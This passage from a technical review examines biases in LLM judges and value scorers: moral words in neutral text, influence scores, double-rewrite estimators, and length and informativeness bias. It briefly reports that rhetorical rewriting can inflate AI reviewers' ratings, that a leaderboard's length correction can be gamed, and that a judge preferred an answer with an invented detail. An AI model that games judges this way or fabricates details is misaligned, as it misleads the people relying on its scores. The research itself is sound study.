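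Skórski and Landowska asked an independent expert about posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. One published example, which no annotator had flagged, is a subtle question about whether the French president should get rid of the "Algerian dictator". In another, the annotators had overlooked the explicit word "immoral". Claude Sonnet 4 assigned all five foundations to that comment, including sanctity, on the grounds that it treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred. The model seems to apply labels liberally, which would lower its miss rate whether or not it had understood the text.

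A document value scorer rarely has to name the moral foundation, so the most relevant July figure is the miss rate for any moral content. Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate was 17.8% on Reddit comments and 15.2% on tweets, even under the any-annotator rule. But neither paper separates texts with moral vocabulary from texts without it, so we can't tell from their miss rates whether a lack of moral words caused the misses.

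### Moral words in neutral text

False alarms were much more common than misses in the German test. Across the same 35 combinations and 150 passages, the models called a passage a moralization 729 times when the human majority had not. Becker and colleagues sorted these errors into three groups: neutral uses of moral vocabulary, passages with too little context, and borderline cases. In the neutral group, words such as "duty", "responsibility" and "wrong" had apparently triggered the false alarms even though the writer was describing something or quoting someone. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, the weakest models in the test, made this mistake most. Borderline cases made up a larger share of the stronger models' false alarms.

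Neutral uses of moral words are common. Every passage in the corpus contained a moral word, but annotators classed only 21% of the passages as moralizations. That share is probably too low, because three experts who rechecked the neutral passages in the test set found another 278 moralizations. Even after their review, 55% of the test passages were neutral, so a scorer that treated every moral word as moralizing would misclassify most of the test set.

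Some of the 729 errors are disputable. The students among the five annotators called 23 to 24% of the passages moralizations, while the experts called 38% moralizations, so the majority vote reflects a fairly narrow view of what counts as one. In 12 passages, at least 80% of the models' answers contradicted at least 80% of the annotators, and the team judged 10 of those passages to be borderline.

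One of the team's examples of a neutral passage is a historian's account of the world wars, which blames politicians for their "breathtaking recklessness" and compares the slaughter to the plague. Under the team's definition, it isn't a moralization because it demands nothing, so a model that labels it one is wrong. But the passage does condemn the politicians, and a value scorer with a reasonable rubric could give it credit for that.

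Better instructions reduced the problem. With the barest prompt, Command A had a macro-F1 of 0.55 (here, the average of its F1 scores on moralizations and neutral passages). A prompt that explained the definition step by step raised this to 0.77, and raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 0.36 to 0.68. A vague rubric may therefore cause some of the errors that look like a vocabulary shortcut, because a model without a clear definition relies on obvious moral words.

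Becker's team concludes that models rely strongly on surface cues, based on counts of those cues in the passages on which at least 80% of the people and 80% of the models agreed. Of the 31 agreed moralizations, 28 had five or more moral words, compared with 9 of the 36 agreed neutral passages. Modal verbs such as "must" and "should" appeared in 71% of the moralizations and 22% of the neutral passages. These are correlations from passages where the models gave the same answers as the people, so a model could have reached the right answer either by following the words or by understanding the argument. The models' errors on neutral passages are better evidence for the team's conclusion, because the words in those passages suggest the wrong answer.

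Content filters are closer to safety scorers, but there is less evidence about them. When Skórski and Landowska ran tweets through OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, Azure's filter rejected about 10% of them for abusive or sexual language. About a seventh of the tweets in the collection come from a hate-speech set, so many of the rejections may have been correct. Measuring how often the filter reacts to charged words alone would require separating tweets that abuse people from those that quote or condemn abuse.

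### Stray words in influence scores

Stray words can also distort scores produced without a rubric. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the training text that makes a language model toxic. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given piece of training text counted for slightly more or less. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the *IF-GUIDE* team trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text and scored each document for its estimated contribution to toxic output.

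The scores were a poor guide to which documents to remove. Dropping the 10% with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 21%.

According to Matlin and colleagues, the document scores had mixed together three things:

- function words, such as "the" and "of", that the documents shared with the toxic test prompts
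- isolated odd tokens in otherwise harmless text
- passages that really were toxic

The developer wants to find only the last of these. A long harmless document could presumably get a high score by accumulating enough of the other two.

Coalson's team dealt with the function words by subtracting each token's influence on non-toxic text from its influence on toxic text. A word like "the" helps the model predict both, so most of its score cancels. The team then looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, which excludes isolated high scores, and penalized the model during pretraining for learning from the clustered tokens, which made up 2% of the text. In models of up to a billion parameters, toxicity on new prompts fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and fluency stayed close to normal.

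These influence scores measure a document's effect on a model, whereas a rubric rating measures what the document says. There is no particular reason to expect a prompted scorer to respond to the word "the", so the experiment doesn't show how often value scorers make this kind of error. It is still a reason to be suspicious of any single score for a long document, since the score may come from a few tokens unrelated to what the developer wanted to measure. Checking which passages produce a high score takes little effort.

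### Moral words inside the model

Looking inside a model is another way to check whether it responds to moral words or moral content. Liga and two co-authors did this with 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 2.5-7B, which Maini and colleagues prompted as a safety scorer.

The team wanted to separate three things that earlier research had confused. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. The team wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only one to three tokens, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differ morally, others differ by another kind of norm, such as good manners or prudence, and the rest contrast better and worse things or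 situations without judging anyone's conduct. The team showed each pair with and without "morally" at the end. Five annotators who didn't know the categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed.

Before writing these pairs, the researchers had used 73 other moral pairs to find the ten attention heads in each model that mattered most for moral answers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how far the answer moved. The new pairs showed that these ten heads are not specific to morality. With "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for manners, prudence and the other norms (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without "morally", the ratio was 0.90.

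The team also examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal state that a separate program, a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. Each trained set of features is called a dictionary. The features that had seemed to detect morality mostly detected the cue word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. With the cue word present, 12 of the 14 dictionaries had more features that distinguished moral pairs from other norms than features that distinguished those other norms from each other. Without it, only 3 did. Two of the dictionaries come from the first layer of Qwen 2.5-7B, where the model has done little beyond processing individual words, so features that detect words are to be expected there.

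These features seem to have little influence on the verdict. Removing the features or neurons that distinguish moral pairs from other norms weakened the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by 5 to 10% in some models. Removing the ten general-purpose heads weakened it by a fifth to a quarter. On scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments, removing those heads cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. So a model can contain a detector for the word "morally" and still reach most of its moral verdict without it.

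That is mildly reassuring about cue words in the prompt, but less informative about moral words in a document, because "mocking" is itself a charged word and the pairs can't separate a response to it from an understanding of what happened to the child. Another result is more worrying for value scoring. Without the cue word, the ten heads carried the same share of the effect when something good or bad merely happened to a person as when someone's conduct was at issue. If a scorer depends on the same heads, it could confuse misfortune with misconduct and mark down an account of an accident as if it described an assault.

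The models in these tests completed the phrases without a rubric, but a real scorer is given instructions that probably contain words like "ethical" or "harmful". Features that respond to those words could be active whatever the document says, so active "moral features" are no evidence that the scorer has understood the document. A developer would have to keep the prompt fixed and check whether the features change when the conduct described in the document changes.

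## How can rewriting a document separate style from content?

In existing documents, style and substance vary together. A charity's page about honest dealing has probably been edited, while a forum post that boasts of cheating a customer probably hasn't. If the charity's page gets the higher score, the scorer may have responded to the honesty, the editing or both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, a study of how models review scientific papers, because stronger papers often have more polished and confident prose.

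A counterfactual rewrite changes one attribute of a document and is meant to keep everything else the same. Language models can produce thousands of these rewrites cheaply, but they also make unrequested changes, such as fixing typos, tidying sentences and dropping details. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) show in *RATE* how to cancel many of these side effects. They tested reward models, but the same arithmetic applies to a document value score.

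### Three estimators

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a scorer rewards moral vocabulary. Let s(d) be the score of document d, and let W be 1 if the document contains moral vocabulary and 0 if it doesn't. The developer wants the average change in score when W goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes:

effect = average of [ s(d with W = 1) − s(d with W = 0) ]

Each document exists in only one of the two versions. The naive estimator ignores this and compares two groups of existing documents:

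naive = (mean score where W = 1) − (mean score where W = 0)

Comparing the average scores of documents with and without moral vocabulary gives a naive estimate of its effect, which is biased by other differences between the two groups. Suppose moral vocabulary adds 0.2 points and polish adds 0.4, and 70% of the documents with moral vocabulary are polished, compared with 30% of the others. The naive estimate is then 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36, rather than 0.2. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

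The single-rewrite estimator has a language model produce the missing version. Let Re(d, w) be the rewriter's version of d with the attribute set to w. Each document then contributes one difference:

- if d lacks the attribute: s(Re(d, 1)) − s(d)
- if d has it: s(d) − s(Re(d, 0))

The estimate is the average over all documents. Its weakness is that it always compares a model-rewritten text with an original, so the difference includes every side effect of the rewriting.

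The double-rewrite estimator sends the rewritten text back to the model with the opposite instruction, then compares the two rewrites:

- if d lacks the attribute: s(Re(d, 1)) − s(Re(Re(d, 1), 0))
- if d has it: s(Re(Re(d, 0), 1)) − s(Re(d, 0))

Neither line includes the original's score any more. If the model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both texts in each comparison have correct spelling, so the correction no longer affects the difference between their scores.

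Reber and colleagues also recommend looking at the two groups separately, because the effect can differ between them. Removing the moral words from a sermon might change its score far more than adding moral words to a car manual would.

### A worked example

Suppose again that a scorer gives 1.0 to a plain document without moral words, and adds 0.2 points for moral vocabulary and 0.4 for polish. None of the original documents is polished, and the rewriter polishes every document it rewrites.

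| | Document without moral words | Document with moral words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| First rewrite, which reverses the attribute | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Second rewrite, which restores it | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 | 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2 | 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2 |

The single rewrite gives the wrong estimate in both columns. It adds the effect of the polish to the true effect for the document without moral words, and subtracts it for the document with them. The subtraction makes a feature that raises the score appear to lower it.

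The single rewrite's overall estimate therefore depends on the mixture of documents. If 80% of the sample lacks moral words, it gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.44, more than twice the true effect. An evenly split sample would give 0.2, but only because the two errors cancel. Two developers could test the same scorer with the same rewriter and get different answers because they sampled different websites, whereas the double rewrite gives 0.2 for any mixture.

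### What has to be true for this to work

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it must be as likely to fix typos when it adds moral words as when it removes them. The second is that the side effects' contribution to the score doesn't depend on the target attribute, so polish changes the score by the same amount whether or not a document has moral words.

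In symbols, let Z stand for what the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for what it may change by accident, such as spelling. The second assumption lets us write the score as a(W, Z) + b(ξ). The first means that ξ has the same distribution after every rewrite, so b(ξ) has the same average in both texts and cancels:

[ a(1, Z) + average b(ξ) ] − [ a(0, Z) + average b(ξ) ] = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)

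The team presents these as sufficient conditions for the method to work, but neither is certain to hold for a value scorer.

The first assumption fails if side effects build up. Suppose polish from the second pass adds another 0.1 points. The double rewrite then gives 0.1 for documents without moral words, 0.3 for those with them, and 0.14 for the sample in which 80% lack them. Some accumulation is plausible. When Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 strengthen the presentation of papers, the first pass raised the AI reviewers' ratings by 0.38 points on average, and a second pass with the same instructions brought the total gain to about 0.5. That model was told to improve the papers, though, so incidental polish may accumulate less.

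The double rewrite also fails when one direction is harder than the other. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two model judges rated straightforward rewrites from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini gave an average of 7.97 to rewrites that removed an attribute and 9.38 to those that added one, while GPT-4.1-mini gave 8.43 and 9.44. In a severe example, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a summary of treatments for anxiety less helpful, and it produced "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that helpful again, it could only request more details, because the information was gone. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the final version 0.040. The double rewrite compares the last two, so for this text it suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, although the original scored more than three times as high as the unhelpful version.

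The second assumption fails if moral words raise the score more in polished prose. If they add 0.2 points in rough text but 0.5 in polished text, the double rewrite gives 0.5, because it compares only polished texts. That figure would be right for an edited magazine but would overstate the effect in a crawl of forum posts. The scoring rule can also make the assumption fail. A page already at the top of a 0 to 5 scale can't gain 0.4 for polish. And if the highest-scoring chunk determines a document's score, as in Maini and colleagues' pipeline, changing any other chunk may have no effect.

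### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested whether the correction works in practice on cases where they already knew the effect. In the first, they asked how much starting with a vowel affects a film review's score from a reward model. The effect should be close to zero. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel.

One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the whole set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the team added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

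The second test treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be about zero. The team resampled around 9,000 reviews into mixtures ranging from one in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed closely with the mixture. The single-rewrite estimate began near zero and drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved. In a third test, where the true effect was unknown but should have been constant, the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was steadier.

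These are good but easy tests of the method's main claim. Correcting typos is close to an ideal side effect because GPT-4o does it nearly every time and in both directions. The tests provide less evidence about side effects that change the meaning.

### Length, complexity and sentiment in reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the naive and double-rewrite estimators to several leading open reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The team suggests that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

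Four of the published examples, all short answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, give an idea of the size of the correction. GPT-4o's longer versions scored 0.029 higher than the originals on average (typical scores were around 0.1), but only 0.004 higher than the versions it produced by shortening them again. Most of the apparent reward for length in these four cases came from something else that changed in the first rewrite, probably tidier prose.

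The result may depend on how an answer is made longer. GPT-4o was prompted to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding. When people write longer answers, they often include more information. A reward model could give no extra credit for padding and still score long answers higher for their content, in which case both estimates would be correct but would measure different effects. For value scores, the effect of padding is usually the relevant one, because added information is part of a document's content, not its style.

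NCSOFT, a Korean games company, built a reward model to correct several suspected biases of an earlier one, FsfairX, including its preference for length. The naive estimate showed a large improvement. The double rewrite showed a smaller one and suggested that the new model may have started to penalize complexity, which the naive estimate did not show.

### When polish is the attribute

The double rewrite cancels out changes the rewriter makes without being asked. Polish is one of those changes, so a developer who wants to measure its effect will lose part of that effect too. A model can easily turn a rough forum post into smooth prose, but it is unlikely to recover the original's roughness when asked to reverse the change. If polish raises a score by 0.4 points and the model removes only half of it on the way back, the measured effect would be 0.2 points.

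Using a neutral rewrite as the control, where the model only rephrases the text, has the same drawback. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish human writing with neutral prompts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%, so rephrasing alone makes texts more alike in style. If a neutral rewrite already contains three quarters of the polish, subtracting its score from the fully polished version's leaves only 0.1 of the 0.4 points.

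Comparing the original directly with the polished version, as in the study of Wikipedia-style rewriting, captures the full effect of polishing but also the effect of any accidental change in content. A better comparison might use text that people have edited, or clean text to which a simple program adds typos and awkward punctuation. The program doesn't change the meaning, though its errors may not resemble those of real writers.

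Li and colleagues found another way to separate a feature's effect from the effect of rewriting itself. They took 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two models rewrite each one in opposite directions on six features of presentation, always starting from the original. One feature was how prominently a paper announces its contributions. The AI reviewers' ratings rose by 0.19 points on average when the rewriter made the contributions more prominent, but they rose by 0.05 even when it made them less prominent. The difference of 0.14 is a better estimate of the effect of prominence than the 0.19. Each text is rewritten only once, so polish can't build up, but the method still works only if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions.

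Their results also show why the original's score is a poor reference point. The version that emphasized a paper's evidence gained 1.05 points on average if the reviewer had originally rated the paper 1 to 3, but lost 0.19 if it had rated it 8 to 10. Low-rated papers also tended to gain when the rewriter made their evidence less prominent. The quality ratings from human reviewers showed no such pattern. The most likely explanation is chance, since a very low score is often partly bad luck and a second score will usually be higher. A developer who rewrites only the documents that a value scorer rated highest would probably see their scores fall whatever the rewrite changed. Comparing two rewrites avoids this problem.

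### Does the moral content survive?

The side effect of rewriting that would most damage value scores is a change in the text's moral content. In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) measured how much models change it. They gave 12 open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, 20,980 short texts from tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. Half of the texts expressed at least one of the five moral foundations, and the rest expressed none. The models had to revise, rewrite or continue each text, sometimes with an added instruction about its moral content.

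A moral-content classifier, ME2-BERT, scored each theme from 0 to 1 before and after. The team summarized the changes in two measures. The vertical shift is the average change in the five scores, with extra weight for a score that crosses 0.5:

φ(x) = x + 0.5 · σ(10(x − 0.5))

vertical shift = average over the five themes of [ φ(score after) − φ(score before) ]

As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one theme rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the others don't change, the vertical shift is about 0.09. The horizontal shift is the share of the ten pairs of themes that change order in the ranking.

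| Instruction | Vertical shift (range of model averages) | Horizontal shift (range of model averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Revise and emphasize any moral content | 0.18 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Revise and weaken a named theme | −0.21 to 0.06 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Plain revising and rewriting hardly changed the overall strength of moral expression and added little to texts that had none, which is encouraging for neutral controls. In a smaller check, GPT-4o, the rewriter that Reber and colleagues used, also preserved the moral profile of texts it simply rewrote.

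The order of the themes was less stable, with up to a quarter of the pairs swapping places. Some of these swaps are probably trivial, because two themes that both score close to zero can change order without any visible change in the text. Larger changes in individual texts can also offset each other, leaving only a small average shift. Greco and colleagues used only the moral texts on which ME2-BERT matched the human labels exactly, about 13% of those available. These are probably the clearest cases, so scores for subtler texts could be less stable.

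The results for instructions about moral content are more worrying, because a test of moral vocabulary has to use similar instructions. When asked to intensify a named theme while revising, the models produced average vertical shifts of 0.20 to 0.70. When asked to weaken it, most produced much smaller shifts, and two of the twelve slightly increased moral expression. A double rewrite with such a model wouldn't return the text to its starting level, so the comparison would cover only part of the attribute's range. A developer should therefore check that the second rewrite removed the moral words, and a word count is enough for this.

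A rewrite can keep exactly the same moral profile and still change the substance. Changing "sound" to "failing" in the passage about the mechanic turns honest service into a swindle, but the passage is still about fairness. Similarity measures based on embeddings can miss the same kind of change. In the polishing experiment by Sourati and colleagues, 87% of the rewrites had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals, but reversing a single word in a long document might barely lower that figure. *Secret Keepers*, an earlier paper from the same group (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), includes a student's complaint about 10 days of rain. A model asked to improve the syntax and grammar, and to make other necessary revisions, changed the 10 days to "the past few days". That loss is harmless, but a similar one could remove the detail that makes an act cruel.

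### A design for value scores

A better test changes style and substance separately, then together. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used this test on model judges that rate research ideas. They took 600 ideas from published papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or more confident wording. Others changed the substance by stripping content from the idea, introducing a logical flaw or adding real information. A third group changed both, for example by presenting a flawed idea in confident language. A plain version served as the reference, and a simple paraphrase showed the effect of rewriting alone.

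Their measure of style bias is the absolute difference between the judge's scores for the styled version and the paraphrase. It is defined by subtracting the paraphrase's change from the plain version's score from the styled version's change, but the plain version's score cancels out. Because the measure ignores the sign of the difference, random variation in the judge's scores also counts as bias, so even a fair judge would rarely have a measured bias of zero.

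They also measured how often a judge gave the better idea the higher score. Without this second measure, one specialized reviewing model would have ranked as the best judge. When it received background literature along with each idea, its style bias was only 0.078, against an average of 0.566 for the general-purpose judges. But it had largely stopped distinguishing between ideas, and it never gave the better one a higher score.

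For a value scorer, the substance should be conduct. A developer could start with real documents and have people edit a few words in each, so that the same mechanic is honest in one version and cheats in the other. The rewriter then produces a neutral rewrite and a styled rewrite of each, for example with added moral vocabulary. All four texts have been through the rewriter once, which gives:

style effect = ½ [ s(honest, styled) − s(honest, neutral) ] + ½ [ s(cheating, styled) − s(cheating, neutral) ]

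substance effect = ½ [ s(honest, neutral) − s(cheating, neutral) ] + ½ [ s(honest, styled) − s(cheating, styled) ]

The style effect is worth reporting separately for honest conduct and for cheating. If moral vocabulary raises the score of honest conduct by 0.6 and that of cheating by 0.1, the scorer may be giving reasonable credit for explicit approval of honesty. If it raises both by 0.4, the scorer is rewarding the words regardless of the conduct. When the style is polish, the developer should also compare against the unedited originals, for the reasons above.

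Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Choosing suitable documents is harder, because some lack the attribute being changed. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the clothes ended up "annoyingly the same size". A parts catalogue would probably be just as unsuitable for a test of moral tone. Models also refuse to rewrite some texts. In the experiment by Greco and colleagues, this happened with about 6% of texts even when the instructions didn't mention morality, and models might refuse more often when given the most harmful documents that a safety scorer has to judge.

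Finally, human raters must check the versions. They should see them in random order, without knowing which is which or how the scorer rated them. For each version, they should say who does what to whom and what the text recommends, then score it with the rubric. A small group of raters can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference between the versions' scores isn't enough. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) instead uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of 0.30 points or more in either direction. It applied this test to answers with a marker, such as an appeal to authority, added above or below otherwise identical text. The raters' scores passed, which supports treating the model judges' reactions to the markers as bias.

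The check matters most for the strongest changes of style. Two annotators compared samples of Ji and colleagues' rewrites with the originals and judged that the substance had stayed the same in 39 of 40 paraphrases, but in only 35 of 40 versions that combined three kinds of hype. If a similar share of a value scorer's test documents changed in substance, and each change moved the score by 2 points in the same direction, the average would be off by 0.25, more than the whole effect in the worked example. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that checks needn't catch every faulty rewrite, as long as the remaining errors are small compared with the effect under study. When raters find a faulty rewrite, the developer should discard all versions of that document, because removing only the faulty one would leave the groups with different sets of documents.

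## Do longer documents score higher?

Some model judges prefer the longer of two answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and others don't. Most of the evidence comes from these pairwise comparisons. A document value scorer rates one document at a time, and the way its rubric combines passages may affect the score more than any bias toward long texts.

### The early findings

This preference is usually called length bias or verbosity bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested for it with 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one, doubling the number of items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 2. All three judges correctly rated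 identical answers as ties.

Repeating a list is an obvious kind of padding. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary chatbot conversations instead, and compared the judges' choices with people's:

length bias = P(judge disagrees | people preferred the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people preferred the longer)

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. People also tended to prefer the longer conversation, so the measure is meant to show how much more strongly the judges prefer it than people do.

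Mistakes in the human choices can inflate the measured length bias, though. Suppose the longer text is really better in 70% of pairs, and people choose the wrong text in a random 10% of pairs. A perfect judge would disagree with them in 5% of the pairs where they chose the longer text and in 21% of those where they chose the shorter. Its measured length bias would be the difference, 0.16, so part of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from human mistakes.

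Researchers found the same tendency in other settings. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters won more often before a GPT-4-Turbo judge as their arguments grew from 100 to 300 words, and the judges favoured longer arguments even when they were less persuasive. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that training chatbots with reward models relies on response length "to a surprising extent". The double rewrites by Reber and colleagues have since cast doubt on how much of the length bias in reward models is real.

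### Correcting a leaderboard for length

Length bias became a practical problem for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this score was easy to manipulate. When they told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise, its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9%. The win rate was 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

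Their correction starts with a formula that predicts the judge's choice between model m and baseline b on instruction x:

P(judge prefers m) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

As before, σ converts the total into a probability. The θ terms stand for the models' overall quality, γ_x for the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms for how much that difficulty affects each model. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect, which the team estimated separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has much the same effect as a large one.

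To estimate the win rate at equal length, they set Δ to zero and averaged over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

This narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the rise could still be chance (p = 0.07).

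The correction can't separate the effect of length from the effects of whatever varies with it. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by deliberately cutting short the answers that the model is bad at. The formula would then attribute the losses to short length and score the model too highly. To prevent this, they added a small penalty for large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first. Correcting value scores for length in the same way would cause a similar problem, because long web documents also differ in content from short ones.

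### Padding and completeness

A direct test has to vary length and content separately. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* with two sets of answer pairs. For 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on a short answer without adding facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. For 25 truncated pairs, Soumik cut a full answer at the end of a sentence, reducing the average length from 485 words to 182.

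Either set alone would leave the cause of a preference unclear. A judge that scores only on length and one that scores only on completeness would both choose the full answer over the truncated one. With the padded pairs, the length judge would still choose the longer text, but the completeness judge would call a tie or even choose the shorter one. A judge that can't recognize completeness might also call the padded pairs ties, but it would do badly on the truncated pairs.

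Soumik measured the preference for padding as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The table shows this figure for a plain prompt and for one that asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. Soumik ran the second prompt with the answers in both orders.

| Judge | Preference for padding, plain prompt | Preference for padding, rubric and reasoning | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
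|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges nearly always recognized the complete answer. The longer text is about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one in both the padded and the truncated pairs, so relative length alone can't explain the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, chose the longer text in at most 70% of the padded pairs but in all the truncated ones.

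The differences between judges are less certain. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter text in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called nearly all the other pairs ties. In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik kept those pairs, treating the original as the longer text. A judge that always chose Gemini's expanded version, regardless of length, would therefore score +0.36. Even the two highest figures may partly reflect a preference for the expanded version's style.

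With the rubric, every judge preferred padding on balance, including the two that hadn't with the plain prompt. The rubric's criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have drawn the judges' attention to whatever looked thorough. Since a value scorer always has a rubric, GPT-4o's near-neutral result with the plain prompt is probably a poor guide to how it would score documents. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, but pretraining pipelines often use even older or smaller ones.

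A complete answer to a question is nearly always better than half of one, but the rest of a web document can make its values better or worse. For example, a story about a dishonest mechanic is better if it ends with his apology, while an article on honest dealing is worse if it ends by recommending a swindle.

### Length or information

Extra text usually contains extra information, and a judge may be responding to that. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They call an answer informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To separate this from length, they calculated two measures, each a difference in how often the judge agreed with people:

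length bias = accuracy when people preferred the longer answer − accuracy when they preferred the shorter

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative

The first is the quantity Saito and colleagues used, expressed as agreement instead of disagreement. For the second, GPT-4o, without access to the image, labeled which answer was more informative.

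When GPT-4o acted as the judge on one benchmark, it agreed with people in 85.3% of cases where they chose the more informative answer and in only 26.3% of the others. Its informativeness bias was therefore 59 percentage points, compared with a length bias of 33. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the picture didn't show. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. But when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name couldn't be determined.

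When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the informativeness bias shrank but didn't disappear. GPT-4o's fell from 59 to 45 points, and across four judges and two benchmarks the remaining bias was between 26 and 46 points. They conclude that a preference for information is the root cause of length bias. Showing this would also require the opposite test, with pairs that are equally informative but differ in length. Soumik's padded pairs come close to this, and some judges still preferred the longer text. However, elaboration may count as informative under Zou and colleagues' definition even if it adds no facts. An analysis from 2024, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes, supports their conclusion for text-only judges. It found that longer responses win mainly because they carry more information, measured by how unpredictable the text is.

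The distinction matters for value scores because a rubric may make the score depend on detail. The safety rubric of Maini and colleagues, which *Follow the Gradient* reprints, gives a 3 to brief mentions of crimes without detailed descriptions and a 4 to detailed references to illegal activities. A long account of a burglary can therefore deserve a higher harm score than a short one. But on a scale where higher is better, more detail about how a mechanic deceives his customers should not raise the score. If it does, the scorer is making much the same mistake as the judge that preferred the invented park name.

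### Scoring one document at a time

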